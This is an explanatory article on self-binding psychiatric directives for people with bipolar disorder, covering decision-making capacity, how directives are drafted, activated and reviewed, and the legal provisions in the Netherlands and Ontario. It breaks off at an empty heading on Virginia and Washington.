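# Self-binding psychiatric directives and advance consent to be overridden

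## What is a self-binding directive?

A self-binding directive is a document in which a person who is well asks clinicians to admit or treat them during a future episode of mental illness, even if they refuse at the time. An older name for it is a Ulysses contract. Psychiatrists, lawyers and philosophers have discussed these directives mostly in connection with bipolar disorder, in which periods of extreme mood come and go and a person can learn from past episodes what the next one is likely to be like.

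Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When well, he can list the early signs of an episode: fast speech, irritability, grandiose ideas, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Once one is under way, he believes he is healthy and everyone else has the diagnosis wrong, so he refuses treatment. His family often reports the signs, but at that stage he still seems able to manage the risks, so clinicians typically judge that he falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment and intervene only after the damage is done. For three years P has therefore asked, when well, to be compulsorily admitted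 at the start of an episode, "even if I seem to still have some control", although he says he hates compulsory admission.

### Bipolar disorder and mania

Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania, an abnormally high or irritable mood with a surge of energy, and episodes of depression. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Bipolar disorder* (2025) that 37 million people, about 1 in 200, had it in 2021. A person in a manic episode may sleep little, talk fast, overspend, take sexual and other risks, and hold grandiose or persecutory beliefs. Under the diagnostic definition in *Bipolar Disorder* (2025), from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a manic episode lasts at least seven days or is severe enough to need hospital care. P's episodes last a few months.

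Mood usually returns to a healthy baseline between episodes, and self-binding depends on this recovery. P has been manic, recovered and looked back on the damage many times, so when he is well he knows a good deal about what he will choose when manic. Someone writing instructions for their own future dementia has no comparable experience.

The damage from mania tends to outlast the mood. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) mentions spending that ranges from a few pairs of shoes to whole properties, the risk of bankruptcy, infidelity, unwanted pregnancy and higher divorce rates. NIMH adds job loss and family discord. Yet mania can also feel wonderful, which is partly why people refuse treatment. The paper cites early evidence that 25% to 30% of people with the disorder have mixed feelings about mania. It also includes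 one clinician's account of a relapse-prevention group in which only one of ten members wanted the mania to stop. People who value mania even when they are well have little reason to sign a directive against it. A directive suits people who, like P, reverse their view of treatment when they fall ill.

Mania is the standard case, but people have also written such documents for other states. Kay Jamison, an American professor of psychiatry who has bipolar disorder, overdosed on lithium in a state that combined manic energy with despair. Gergel and Owen report that she has since written such an agreement, asking for hospital care and electroconvulsive therapy if that state returns, even if she is unwilling at the time.

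### Decision-making capacity

Much of the argument about self-binding turns on decision-making capacity: the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. English law defines its absence. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
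- retain that information;
- use or weigh it as part of the process of making the decision;
- communicate the decision, by talking, by sign language or by any other means.

Under the Act, a person who holds the relevant information in mind for only a short time can still count as retaining it, and one who follows an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as understanding it. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A person may lack it for some decisions but not others, as Coventry City Council notes in *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, and may lose it only temporarily.

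Gergel and Owen report that incapacity in mania is associated with a loss of insight, meaning awareness that one is ill, and a loss of appreciation, meaning the ability to apply to oneself what one understands in the abstract. Among general hospital patients, incapacity more often involves a failure of cognitive abilities. Someone in a manic episode might therefore understand and remember everything a doctor says about the dangers of going untreated and still not think that any of them applied to him. Under the English test for capacity, his difficulty would lie in using or weighing the information.

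The most recent study that Gergel and Owen cite found impaired capacity in 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. But a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (2020) reports that, in one systematic review of mixed psychiatric patients, the median share who could make treatment decisions was 71%. Patients also tend to regain capacity. In an English study of psychiatric inpatients, 83% of those who lacked capacity on admission had regained it after a month of treatment, according to *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* (2020).

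The 97% figure comes from people who were already ill enough to be on a ward, so it doesn't measure how many have lost capacity in the first days of an episode, when P wants somebody to intervene.

### What makes a directive self-binding

The name "Ulysses contract" comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus, called Ulysses in Latin, wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. He told them not to release him however much he begged, and the ship sailed past.

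Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, compared the definitions in 50 academic articles and found four recurring elements:

- the directive is a type of advance decision-making document;
- it contains a request for treatment in a future mental health crisis;
- it instructs clinicians to override a refusal and arrange involuntary treatment;
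- the person cannot revoke it in the situation for which they wrote it.

Most definitions combined several of these, but some left out one or more. The other features depend on the bar on revocation, because if P could cancel his directive during an episode by saying no, the refusal he had foreseen would defeat it.

The terms for these documents are not settled. Here, a psychiatric advance directive is any document that states in advance what mental health care a person wants or refuses, though some writers keep the term for documents with legal force, according to *Whose voice is heard?* (2026). A self-binding directive is one kind of psychiatric advance directive. A joint crisis plan is a related document that a patient and the treating team write together, with help from a mental health professional outside the team. It grew out of the "crisis plan" of the mental health survivors' movement,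 according to *Advance decision-making in mental health* (Owen, Gergel and colleagues, 2019). *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) compares the three kinds of document. The table follows that comparison and takes the typical contents of a joint crisis plan from *Advance statements in mental healthcare*.

| | Ordinary psychiatric advance directive | Joint crisis plan | Self-binding directive |
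|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The person, alone if they wish | The person and the treating team | The person and the treating team |
| Typical contents | Treatments the person wants or refuses | Warning signs, preferred treatments, people to contact | Treatment preferences, plus the conditions for involuntary admission or treatment |
| Advance consent to involuntary care | No | No | Yes |
| Can the person revoke it during the crisis? | Usually | Usually | No |

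The categories overlap more in law than in the table. Several US states, for example, make ordinary advance statements irrevocable while a person lacks capacity, and Stephenson and colleagues count this irrevocability as an element of self-binding.

Self-binding directives also differ in purpose from crisis plans and similar documents. Trials of those documents usually test whether they reduce compulsory admissions. A person who writes a self-binding directive is asking to be admitted, and sooner than would otherwise happen under the law. If P's directive worked as he intends, he might well be hospitalised against his will sooner than he is now, and he would count that as a success.

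### Capacity-sensitive and capacity-insensitive directives

The four elements do not cover whether a directive also overrides the refusal of a person who still has decision-making capacity, a question that divides the literature. Stephenson and colleagues call a directive capacity-insensitive if it does, and capacity-sensitive if it overrides a refusal only when the person lacks capacity. Many of the definitions they collected do not specify which kind of directive they describe.

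Gergel and Owen's own proposal is capacity-sensitive. When P's warning signs appear, his team first offers him the treatment named in his directive. If he refuses, assessors test his capacity straight away, and they must consider the signs he listed as evidence about his condition. They can detain and treat him only if they find that he has lost capacity. He can change or revoke the directive whenever he has capacity.

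The contrasting example comes from the Netherlands, under the law in force when Gergel and Owen were writing. A woman with bipolar disorder had a directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if at least two of eight warning signs occurred. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents and neglecting her personal care. As Gergel and Owen read the Dutch model, the signs were sufficient by themselves, and nobody had to establish that she could no longer decide for herself. Their worry is plain enough from the list, since people who are perfectly well also buy presents and invite friends to dinner. (A capacity-insensitive directive may of course catch someone who has in fact lost capacity. It just does not depend on that.)

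P's request is hard to classify. He wants to be admitted even if he still seems to have some control, which sounds capacity-insensitive. Gergel and Owen would treat his warning signs as grounds for suspecting that the control is only apparent, and would have assessors decide whether he lacks capacity. Whether that gives P what he asked for depends on how often assessors would find incapacity so early.

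The distinction matters when reading the older literature because writers on opposite sides have sometimes been discussing different documents. One common objection compares self-binding to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought no free person could validly do. Stephenson and colleagues argue that this objection applies only to capacity-insensitive directives. The name "Ulysses contract" often carries the capacity-insensitive meaning. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) describes such contracts as usually meant for a time when the patient is most likely still legally competent, partly because the term also covers agreements with people who have addictions.

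### Early proposals

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, date the promotion of these directives to the 1970s. The academic debate began slightly later, and the earliest article that Stephenson and colleagues found appeared in 1981. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert discussed the idea for people with recurrent mania. Howell, Diamond and Wikler defended what they called binding voluntary commitment against the usual charge of paternalism. As Lundahl and colleagues summarise their argument, a clinician who refuses to make such an arrangement with a patient who wants one infringes the patient's liberty.

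Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist best known for attacking involuntary treatment, approached the idea differently. The subtitle of Szasz (1982), *The psychiatric will*, offers protection against both "psychosis" (his quotation marks) and psychiatry. On Lundahl and colleagues' reading, a person would write the will while competent and others would apply it once illness had made the person incompetent, so that the patient could have the benefits of involuntary treatment without formal compulsory care. *Whose voice is heard?* traces psychiatric advance directives in general back to this proposal, including the many that people now write to refuse treatment.

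The law professor Rebecca Dresser made much of the early criticism, beginning with *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982), a law-review article on the "voluntary commitment contract". One legal objection was that courts and legislatures had little basis for holding a person to an earlier consent while that person was resisting. In their review, Stephenson and colleagues found two further objections only in Dresser's articles. The first is that nobody can reliably predict how a crisis will escalate, so clinicians would admit some people who did not need admission. The second is that enforcing an agreement between patient and doctor takes the power of the state if the patient physically resists, however gentle the agreement looks on paper.

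### How binding is "binding"?

A directive can bind its author, so that a later refusal no longer stops treatment, and it can also bind clinicians, so that they have to provide the treatment. Most directives bind clinicians weakly, if at all.

In the United States such documents are largely advisory, and a treating physician can override them in an emergency. Lundahl and colleagues suggest that fear of liability is one reason, since staff could face legal trouble for either following or ignoring a directive. Gergel and Owen note that in England a person can set down wishes about future psychiatric care, but the statement does not authorise the compulsory treatment the person is asking for. Even the Dutch provisions, in place since 2008, only permit compulsory treatment once various procedural safeguards are satisfied, and do not guarantee it.

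In many places, a self-binding directive works as a request and as evidence. It gives clinicians the patient's own account of how an episode begins, what harm it does and what the patient, when well, wants them to do, and they weigh all this under the ordinary law of compulsory treatment. The directive may help a lot if the patient's early symptoms look unremarkable to a doctor who has never met him. But P could write his directive with great care and find, in the next episode, that nobody acts on it. For that reason, Gergel and Owen want formal recognition for these documents and some way of holding services to account when clinicians fail to invoke or follow them.

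## How is a self-binding directive written, put into effect and kept in check?

For P's directive to work, he has to learn that such a document exists and find someone to help him write it. Perhaps years later, a clinician who may never have met him has to find it, recognise the signs it describes and act within days. Much of the evidence about where this goes wrong comes from research teams in Bochum, Amsterdam and London, who questioned patients, relatives and professionals between 2017 and 2021. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares their results. Of the three countries, only the Netherlands has a law that explicitly provides for self-binding directives, yet people in all three raised much the same practical problems, such as patients never having heard of the directives and staff being unable to find them in a crisis.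 Participants shared philosophers' worry about undue influence, but hardly raised other philosophical objections, such as whether a past self may bind a present one.

These interviewees were inclined to approve of the idea, so their complaints are probably better evidence than their approval. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (a separate paper with the same main title), the Dutch team of van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. They warn that people who had decided against a directive might think differently. The German interviewees were judging something their law does not offer.

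Two sets of recommendations address such problems. In their 2023 review, Stephenson and colleagues call for pilots of capacity-sensitive directives, with safeguards covering information, capacity assessment, help with drafting, and independent review once a directive is in use. An expert group from the three countries published its own recommendations in *World Psychiatry* the same year. Scholten, the lead author, sets out the group's advice stage by stage in *Empfehlungen für die Implementierung von Odysseus-Verfügungen aus einer internationalen Perspektive*, a German presentation on implementing Ulysses directives.

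### Deciding to write one

The expert group would offer directives to people whose capacity comes and goes, who tend to refuse hospital when ill, whose symptoms remit between episodes, who understand their illness well, and who have experienced detention and compulsory treatment. Gergel and Owen argue that such experience can make consent to a directive better informed than consent to many ordinary treatments.

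Gergel and Owen also want the impetus to come mainly from the patient. In practice, few patients know enough to ask. *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform* (Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot of an advance planning document with bipolar patients in south-east London. A health professional raised the idea in 32 of 36 cases and the patient in four. One Dutch patient was shocked to learn how long directives had existed without anyone telling her.

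The London participants therefore wanted staff to actively offer a document when patients left hospital, when they joined a community team and again when they left it, since most people were still too ill on the ward. Participants also thought that Black patients, who more often experience discrimination and trauma in mental health care, had especially strong reasons to write a document but less trust in the services offering it. They wanted staff to make the offer to everyone, because staff who approached only the patients they expected to accept could easily miss this group.

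### Drafting, and capacity at the time of writing

A repeated offer from a team that has the power to detain you can become pressure. In Stephenson and colleagues' review, 13 of the 50 articles raised the worry that others might use directives to push people into accepting treatment or admission. Relatives may also apply pressure for their own reasons. The usual response is to involve a third party. Scholten and colleagues suggest a trusted relative or a neutral person such as a peer support worker (someone with experience of mental illness whom the service employs to help others). A psychologist in the Dutch study described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. She thought the partner and the professionals shared a duty to watch each other's influence on the document.

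Gergel and Owen are wary of giving a relative or lay advocate a formal role in drafting and enforcing a directive. Relatives can exert pressure, and they may lack clinical knowledge. During mania the patient may also become angry with them or suspicious of them, and the formal role would strain the relationship further. Gergel and Owen would keep the drafting between patient and clinician, with safeguards, and accept that some risk of influence remains. The neutral helper seems a better answer to the problem of influence, because the helper neither lives with the patient nor decides on detention.

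The London pilot shows what that help involves. Its template, the Crisis PACk (for "Preferences for Admission, treatment and Care"), prompts people to record their preferences for a crisis and lets them request compulsory treatment in advance. The process has three steps:

- **Draft.** The patient works through the form in a private session with a "supporter" from outside their treating team, who reads out the prompts and can type the answers but gives no clinical advice. The average was 38 minutes.
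- **Discuss.** The patient meets a treating clinician and usually a relative or friend, often with the supporter in the chair, to agree recommendations and complete the document. The average was 78 minutes, in a single meeting.
- **Disseminate.** The supporter can help to send out copies.

The two sessions take just under two hours in total, not counting the supporter's calls, coaching and scheduling. Several clinicians worried beforehand about the time, but most later thought it well spent. Patients wanted the first session for various reasons. One said he would otherwise put little time into it, "because I don't really want to be doing it". Others had no computer or feared what the questions would stir up. Written guidance helped much less. Participants rarely looked at it, and the team cut its instructions from seven steps to the three above.

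Of the 36 people who received an offer, 23 accepted, 17 drafted a document and 13 finished one. This completion rate of 36% is within the 30% to 50% range that *Advance decision-making in mental health* gives for research settings. Of those who never started, seven could not be reached and two feared that the stress of the process might cause a relapse. The self-binding request was optional, so the 13 documents may not all be self-binding directives.

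The person must also have capacity when writing the directive. Stakeholders worried less about this stage than about any later one, since people usually write when well. But if nobody recorded an assessment, a clinician or a court may doubt years later whether the person could decide at the time, and the pilot team noted how hard it is to assess capacity in retrospect. They nevertheless kept a full assessment optional, and their form includes a question about whether the clinician has any reason to doubt the person's capacity. Stephenson and colleagues' review recommends routinely assessing capacity at drafting. This stricter rule seems right for a document that will authorise force, and it adds little work when the clinician is already in the room. The CAT-PAD, covered in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare* (2024), was designed for this kind of assessment.

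Finally, the clinician has to explain what the person is signing. The review recommends telling people about the alternatives, the practical risks, and the possibility that staff will override what they say in a crisis. The expert group also recommends "expectation management", because a person who expects more than the service can deliver may lose trust in it altogether.

### Naming the warning signs

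People start to act when they see the signs listed in the directive, and vague signs are hard to use. A Dutch patient said her directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and even she found it difficult to tell when normal excitement was turning into hypomania, the milder state that can precede mania. Another patient's sister phoned the team to say things were going wrong. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was the matter. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

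Describing the signs more precisely helps. Gergel and Owen suggest that people also state how many signs must appear before anyone acts, and patients in the Dutch study found that each episode taught them something they could add to the plan. But an episode can take a new form, and one psychiatrist worried that the next psychosis "will look just a bit different" from the one in the plan.

In Gergel and Owen's model, the list also counts as evidence about capacity. Suppose an assessor meets P for the first time early in an episode. P is fluent, understands the risks of going untreated and gives consistent reasons for refusing treatment. He may well pass an assessment based on that conversation alone, because the assessor cannot see that his views are new. In a personalised capacity assessment, the assessor also compares P with his directive, where he described, while well, what he ordinarily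 values and how his thinking and conduct change when he loses capacity. If P ordinarily cares about his safety and belongings but now calmly explains that strangers are welcome to everything in his flat, the departure from his own standards matters more than his calm.

Letting people define their own signs of incapacity risks circularity. A person could in effect write "when I say I am well, I am ill", and then no refusal could ever count as a real change of mind. The safeguard is that the signs inform the assessment but do not settle it. It would also help if the list named changes other than the refusal itself, as P's does with his fast speech and sudden travelling. The expert group treats self-defined signs as an optional part of the document.

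### Treatments, time limits and trusted people

Directives can refuse treatments as well as request them, and Stephenson and colleagues' review recommends templates with room for both. People may also say what staff should try if the first treatment fails. The Crisis PACk adds preferences for the first 72 hours on a ward, when staff often restrict leave.

Clinicians cannot meet some requests. One Dutch patient had asked to be given biperiden during a psychotic episode. Biperiden relieves the side effects of antipsychotic drugs but does not treat psychosis, so his doctors most likely withheld it on professional grounds. He concluded that they were trying to save money, and said he was "done with them". A frank conversation when the directive was drafted might have prevented this. *The PACT advance decision-making template* describes the forerunner of the Crisis PACk. This earlier template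 separates the patient's own preferences from the recommendations agreed with the clinician, and leaves space for clinicians to endorse them, so a doctor reading it in a crisis can see which parts a colleague has already judged workable.

Views in the three countries differed most over treatment. German professionals were more afraid that detailed instructions would restrict their decisions. Scholten and colleagues link this to German law, which does not let professionals set a directive aside on best-interests grounds. Dutch and British participants worried more about finding a bed. In 2021 Germany had 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 inhabitants, the Netherlands 0.79 and the United Kingdom 0.34. Some German participants feared the opposite, that a doctor would treat the directive as a "carte blanche" and stop considering whether the treatment still suited the patient. Gergel and Owen propose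 that clinicians follow the agreed treatment unless new clinical information justifies a change.

A directive that starts compulsory treatment also needs a way to end it. The review recommends stating a maximum duration, and the expert group wants the directive to describe the circumstances in which treatment must stop. Gergel and Owen suggest also listing signs that capacity is returning, though in their model these guide the clinician or court without binding them. Since capacity often returns within about a month, a fixed term of six weeks, like the Dutch woman's, could keep her in treatment for two weeks after she was able to decide for herself. Staff therefore need to reassess capacity during the admission as well as at its start. German interviewees expected these later assessments to be difficult too.

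Most plans name people to contact. A partner or sibling often notices a change first and can call for help. But professionals in the German study described families in which quarrels about how to live had become mixed up with ideas about illness. Potthoff and colleagues quote one professional who imagined such a relative producing the directive and saying, "But now the time has come." The stakeholders proposed that two professionals, as well as someone close to the patient, confirm that the warning signs are present. A relative could then raise the alarm but could not put the directive into effect alone.

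### Storing and sharing it

A finished directive may still not reach the people who need it. One Dutch patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team did not tell the ward about it until a week after she arrived, and she went without the medication until then. Police, ambulance crews, social services and several hospital teams may all be involved in an emergency, and any of them may not know the directive exists.

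*Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), a British survey of people with bipolar disorder, found that 61% of the 337 respondents with an advance decision said nobody had ever used it in a crisis, and 26% said somebody had. Some of the 61% may have had no crisis since writing theirs, and the survey covered advance decisions in general. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reported a French trial of ordinary directives. Of 107 people in the supported group who completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis within a year, and staff complied in 22 of those cases. Directives in that trial went unused more often than staff refused to follow them, though here too some people will have had no crisis.

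The simplest remedy is to put copies where emergency staff already look. In a Dutch trial of crisis plans (*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, 2014), Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues gave each patient a summary card and put the plan in the electronic records of every emergency psychiatric service the patient might use. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (2025) argues that directives should be fully digital because training staff and supporting patients will not by themselves make a document accessible at night in an unfamiliar hospital. The London team planned an online version that would alert staff and send a copy to the family doctor, but its pilot did not address access in a crisis.

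### Activation

The expert group sets three conditions for activating a directive: the circumstances it describes must have arisen, the person must lack capacity, and a judge must have authorised the intervention. Before anyone uses force, staff or relatives can show the person the directive and remind them what they wanted when well. Several interviewees thought this would persuade some people to accept help voluntarily. A Dutch policy expert knew of patients for whom just having a directive brought enough peace of mind to continue treatment as outpatients.

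If persuasion fails, the directive depends on the capacity assessment. Gergel and colleagues say the main concern about early intervention is how to be sure that capacity is impaired at that point. Critics in the review literature say that clinicians cannot assess capacity reliably at all. Results from structured interviews are more encouraging. The best known, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), takes 20 to 25 minutes and scores understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three consultant psychiatrists each rated the same 39 psychiatric inpatients, and their agreement ranged from 0.96 to 1 across the four parts, where 1 is perfect. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of secure hospital patients, reports agreement above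 0.946 on a similar scale.

These figures overstate how well assessors would agree when a directive is used. The secure hospital raters interviewed patients jointly, so they heard the same answers, whereas in practice two doctors may see a patient hours apart, by which time the patient's mood may have changed. Both studies used hospital inpatients, and agreement is likely to be harder to reach over someone in the first days of an episode. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that, outside research, psychiatrists usually assess capacity by their own clinical judgement, without a structured tool. It also reports the criticism that the MacCAT-T measures mainly intellectual abilities, which mania often leaves intact. Even when two assessors agree, both can be wrong, and no independent test of capacity exists to correct them.

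This example uses invented numbers to show the effects of an imperfect assessment. Suppose that in 100 activations, 70 people have lost capacity and 30 have not. The assessment correctly identifies 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Staff then correctly override 63 refusals and miss 7 people who needed the directive. They correctly find that 24 people can still decide, and wrongly override the refusals of the other 6. The middle column below shows this case. The other columns show the results if assessors require stronger or weaker evidence of incapacity before overriding a refusal.

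| Invented figures, per 100 activations | Stricter | Middle | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people without capacity whom the assessment catches | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Share of people with capacity whom it clears | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct overrides | 56 | 63 | 68 |
| Missed | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrongful overrides | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Wrongful overrides as a share of all overrides | 5% | 9% | 15% |

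Under the stricter threshold, nine fewer people are wrongfully detained than under the looser one, but twelve more go without the help they had asked for. No column avoids both errors. A missed activation means another stripped flat for P, and a wrongful override means staff detain and medicate someone who was entitled to refuse.

The timing matters as much as the threshold. Suppose people choose very early warning signs, so that only 40 of the 100 have lost capacity when staff are called. With equally skilled assessors, the middle threshold now produces 36 correct overrides and 12 wrongful ones, so a quarter of overrides are mistakes. The earlier the warning signs a directive relies on, the more often it will be activated for people who can still decide. Whether someone could validly accept that risk in advance is a separate question.

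Stakeholders in Germany wanted two psychiatrists to assess capacity, one of them independent of the treating team. In the invented example, if both had to find incapacity and their errors were unrelated, about one person in the 100 would be wrongly overridden and about 13 who lacked capacity would be missed. Real errors would overlap, because both psychiatrists would read the same directive and might both be misled by it. A second opinion therefore probably helps less than in this example, and it still slows the response.

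### Independent review

Review by someone outside the clinical team is the main check on a wrongful override, but it can take so long that the directive fails. In the Netherlands the legal procedure can take more than four weeks, while a relapse may develop within days. One psychiatrist described patients who go "from zero to one hundred". A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to begin at once. Authorisation should have been possible within three days but did not come in time. Some professionals concluded from such delays that directives were not worth writing.

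The Dutch researchers propose a special procedure in which the patient's trusted person and treating psychiatrist apply together for authorisation, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. The joint application guards against a relative or doctor acting alone, and the hearing lets the patient object before a judge who is independent of both. Van Melle and colleagues argue that authorisation should take less time than an average relapse. Even then, it could come too late for patients who deteriorate faster than average, and ordinary emergency powers would remain the fallback for them.

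Gergel and Owen would instead have the tribunals and courts that already oversee compulsory treatment in England check that staff are respecting directives. They also want a right of appeal when clinicians decline to follow one.

### Discussion afterwards, and updating

The expert group recommends a meeting after the episode to review whether detention and treatment followed the directive. Van Melle and colleagues recommend including the trusted person. If staff departed from the directive for a good reason, such as a full ward, they can explain why at the meeting. Interviewees in all three countries feared that trust would be lost if nobody explained such departures.

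If the meeting checks only whether staff followed the directive, it could miss that the patient still had capacity. It would also be worth asking whether the signs had been reliable, whether the person now thinks they could have decided for themselves, and whether help came too late. The answers are imperfect evidence, since people may come to approve of treatment that was unjustified at the time, or resent treatment that was justified, but they are still the best basis for revising the directive.

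Without such revision, a directive becomes outdated. Drugs change, relationships end, and the person may come to see mania or hospital differently. A Dutch professional said that ward staff need to be able to trust that a directive matches the patient's current wishes, and doubted that it always did. Van Melle and colleagues propose updating the document after each episode of compulsory care, while the Dutch crisis-plan trial required a review at least once a year. Yearly review matters most for people who stay well, because they have no episode to prompt a revision and their directives may otherwise be the oldest when staff need them.

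## Where does the law allow it?

Many legal systems let people refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, or record preferences that doctors must consider. Few let a person authorise their own detention or forced treatment. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews the statutes of eleven jurisdictions, of which only the Netherlands, Virginia and Washington State stand out as having clear provisions of this kind. Ontario, Canada, which the review did not cover, also has one.

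These four systems differ mainly in who checks the override before it happens. Under Dutch law, a judge reviews every activation. In Ontario and the two American states, an admission can begin without a court's involvement once a professional finds that the person lacks capacity. Ontario and Virginia also require a professional's check around the time the directive is signed.

### The Netherlands

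Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Since 2020 the rules have stood in chapter 4 of the compulsory mental health care act, known as the Wvggz. They set these conditions:

- The writer is at least 16, has decision-making capacity, and draws up the document with the treating clinician.
- An independent physician certifies the writer's capacity.
- The document describes when compulsory care should begin, what care the person wants, how long it may last and when it must stop. It also gives its own period of validity and people to contact.
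- The writer can change or withdraw it only in writing.

Compulsory care in the Netherlands previously had to take place in a psychiatric hospital. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that the current act also allows it elsewhere, for example as forced medication at home.

The directive does not itself authorise force. A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must approve the treatment, according to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. According to the *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the Dutch government's explanatory memorandum to a draft amending bill, the judge considers both whether the circumstances in the directive have arisen and whether the case meets the general criteria for compulsory care,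 which include "serious harm" (*ernstig nadeel*).

It is therefore unclear how much a directive adds. One psychiatrist in the Dutch interview study said that a directive made it possible to step in before the patient met the serious-harm criterion. On the government's account, the patient would have to meet it anyway. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a considerable risk of harm is enough under the act, and harm includes serious financial damage. If a man lost his car and the contents of his flat in one episode, a judge has good reason to see that risk early in the next. P's directive would then be evidence that he had reached the threshold, and would settle which treatment he received, but it would not lower the threshold. Gloeckler and colleagues infer from the act that the person must also have lost capacity, though they find no explicit requirement for a formal assessment.

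An application based on a directive takes too long to reach a judge. The act does not fully set out the procedure, and Scholten and colleagues report that it can take over four weeks. To be safe, clinicians often apply for an ordinary care authorisation instead, or for an emergency order if the patient is deteriorating. The government concedes that the emergency order is what the person wrote the directive to avoid.

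Few Dutch care authorisations are based on a self-binding directive. The official monitoring report, Dwangindezorg.nl's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), lists 15,655 care authorisations in 2023. Those based on a directive had risen from about two a month to about three, still fewer than one in 400. This figure leaves out patients who accepted care voluntarily because of their directive, and those whose clinicians had a directive but made an ordinary application.

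The slow procedure does not fully explain the low use of directives, since use was already low under the 2008 rules. Van Melle and colleagues found that many professionals did not know about directives or had no time to help write one. Some interviewees worried that professionals would see little advantage over the "care card", a simpler, non-binding record of preferences that the act also provides. A nurse practitioner said the courts were not yet used to these applications, so the rarity of applications may itself slow them down. Berghmans and van der Zanden had warned in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules threaten the empowerment that self-binding is supposed to bring patients.

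Scholten, van Melle and Widdershoven proposed the joint application and a ruling within 24 hours in a 2021 article on the new Dutch law. The government's draft bill, *Voorstel van wet*, keeps more of the existing procedure. The clinician in charge tells the institution's medical director that the circumstances described in the directive have arisen. The director obtains a psychiatrist's report and sends a proposal to the public prosecutor, who applies to the court. The judge then has three working days to rule. Once the prosecutor has applied, the clinician may begin temporary compulsory care, limited to the kinds of care listed in the proposal.

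For P, the temporary care would probably matter more than the faster ruling, because treatment could start on the day of the application. But staff could then use force before a judge had heard him, and the application would not need the support of someone close to him, as it would under the academics' proposal. The bill also sets no deadline for the steps before the application and requires only that the prosecutor decide "as soon as possible", so some of the delay could remain. The Dutch Supreme Court commented on the draft in its *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. A later parliamentary document, written after 11 December 2025 and published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, still calls the bill a proposal.

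### Ontario

Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act, 1992 allows self-binding through a power of attorney for personal care, a document in which one person (the grantor) appoints another (the attorney, often a relative or friend) to make decisions if the grantor becomes incapable of making them. Under section 50, the grantor can add clauses that authorise the attorney to use necessary and reasonable force. One clause covers finding out whether the grantor has lost capacity, and another covers taking the grantor to a place for care or treatment, admitting them, and detaining and restraining them there. The grantor can also add a clause giving up the right to ask the province's Consent and Capacity Board to review a finding of incapacity.

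The clauses have no effect unless the grantor states, on an official form, that they understand what the clauses do and how hard it will be to revoke them. A capacity assessor must also examine the grantor after the signing. Assessors are health professionals, such as doctors, psychologists, nurses or social workers, trained for this role. Within 30 days of the signing, the assessor must state in writing that the grantor was capable of personal care and could understand the clauses, and give the facts behind that opinion.

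To revoke the document, the grantor also needs an assessor to have found them capable of personal care within the previous 30 days. If P changed his mind while he was well, telling his attorney would not be enough.

During an episode the model is mostly capacity-sensitive, since the attorney can consent to treatment on P's behalf only once P is incapable of deciding about it. The exception is that the attorney could have P taken to an assessment by force, and the assessor might find him fully capable. That is a real intrusion, though a much smaller one than wrongful detention, and it makes it possible to assess someone who refuses to open the door.

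Ontario's arrangement can work quickly because no judge has to approve the admission first. The waiver of review is harder to defend, because assessors are most likely to make mistakes early in an episode, when P wants them to act. He could also have quick treatment without giving up the right to challenge the finding afterwards.

### Virginia and Washington

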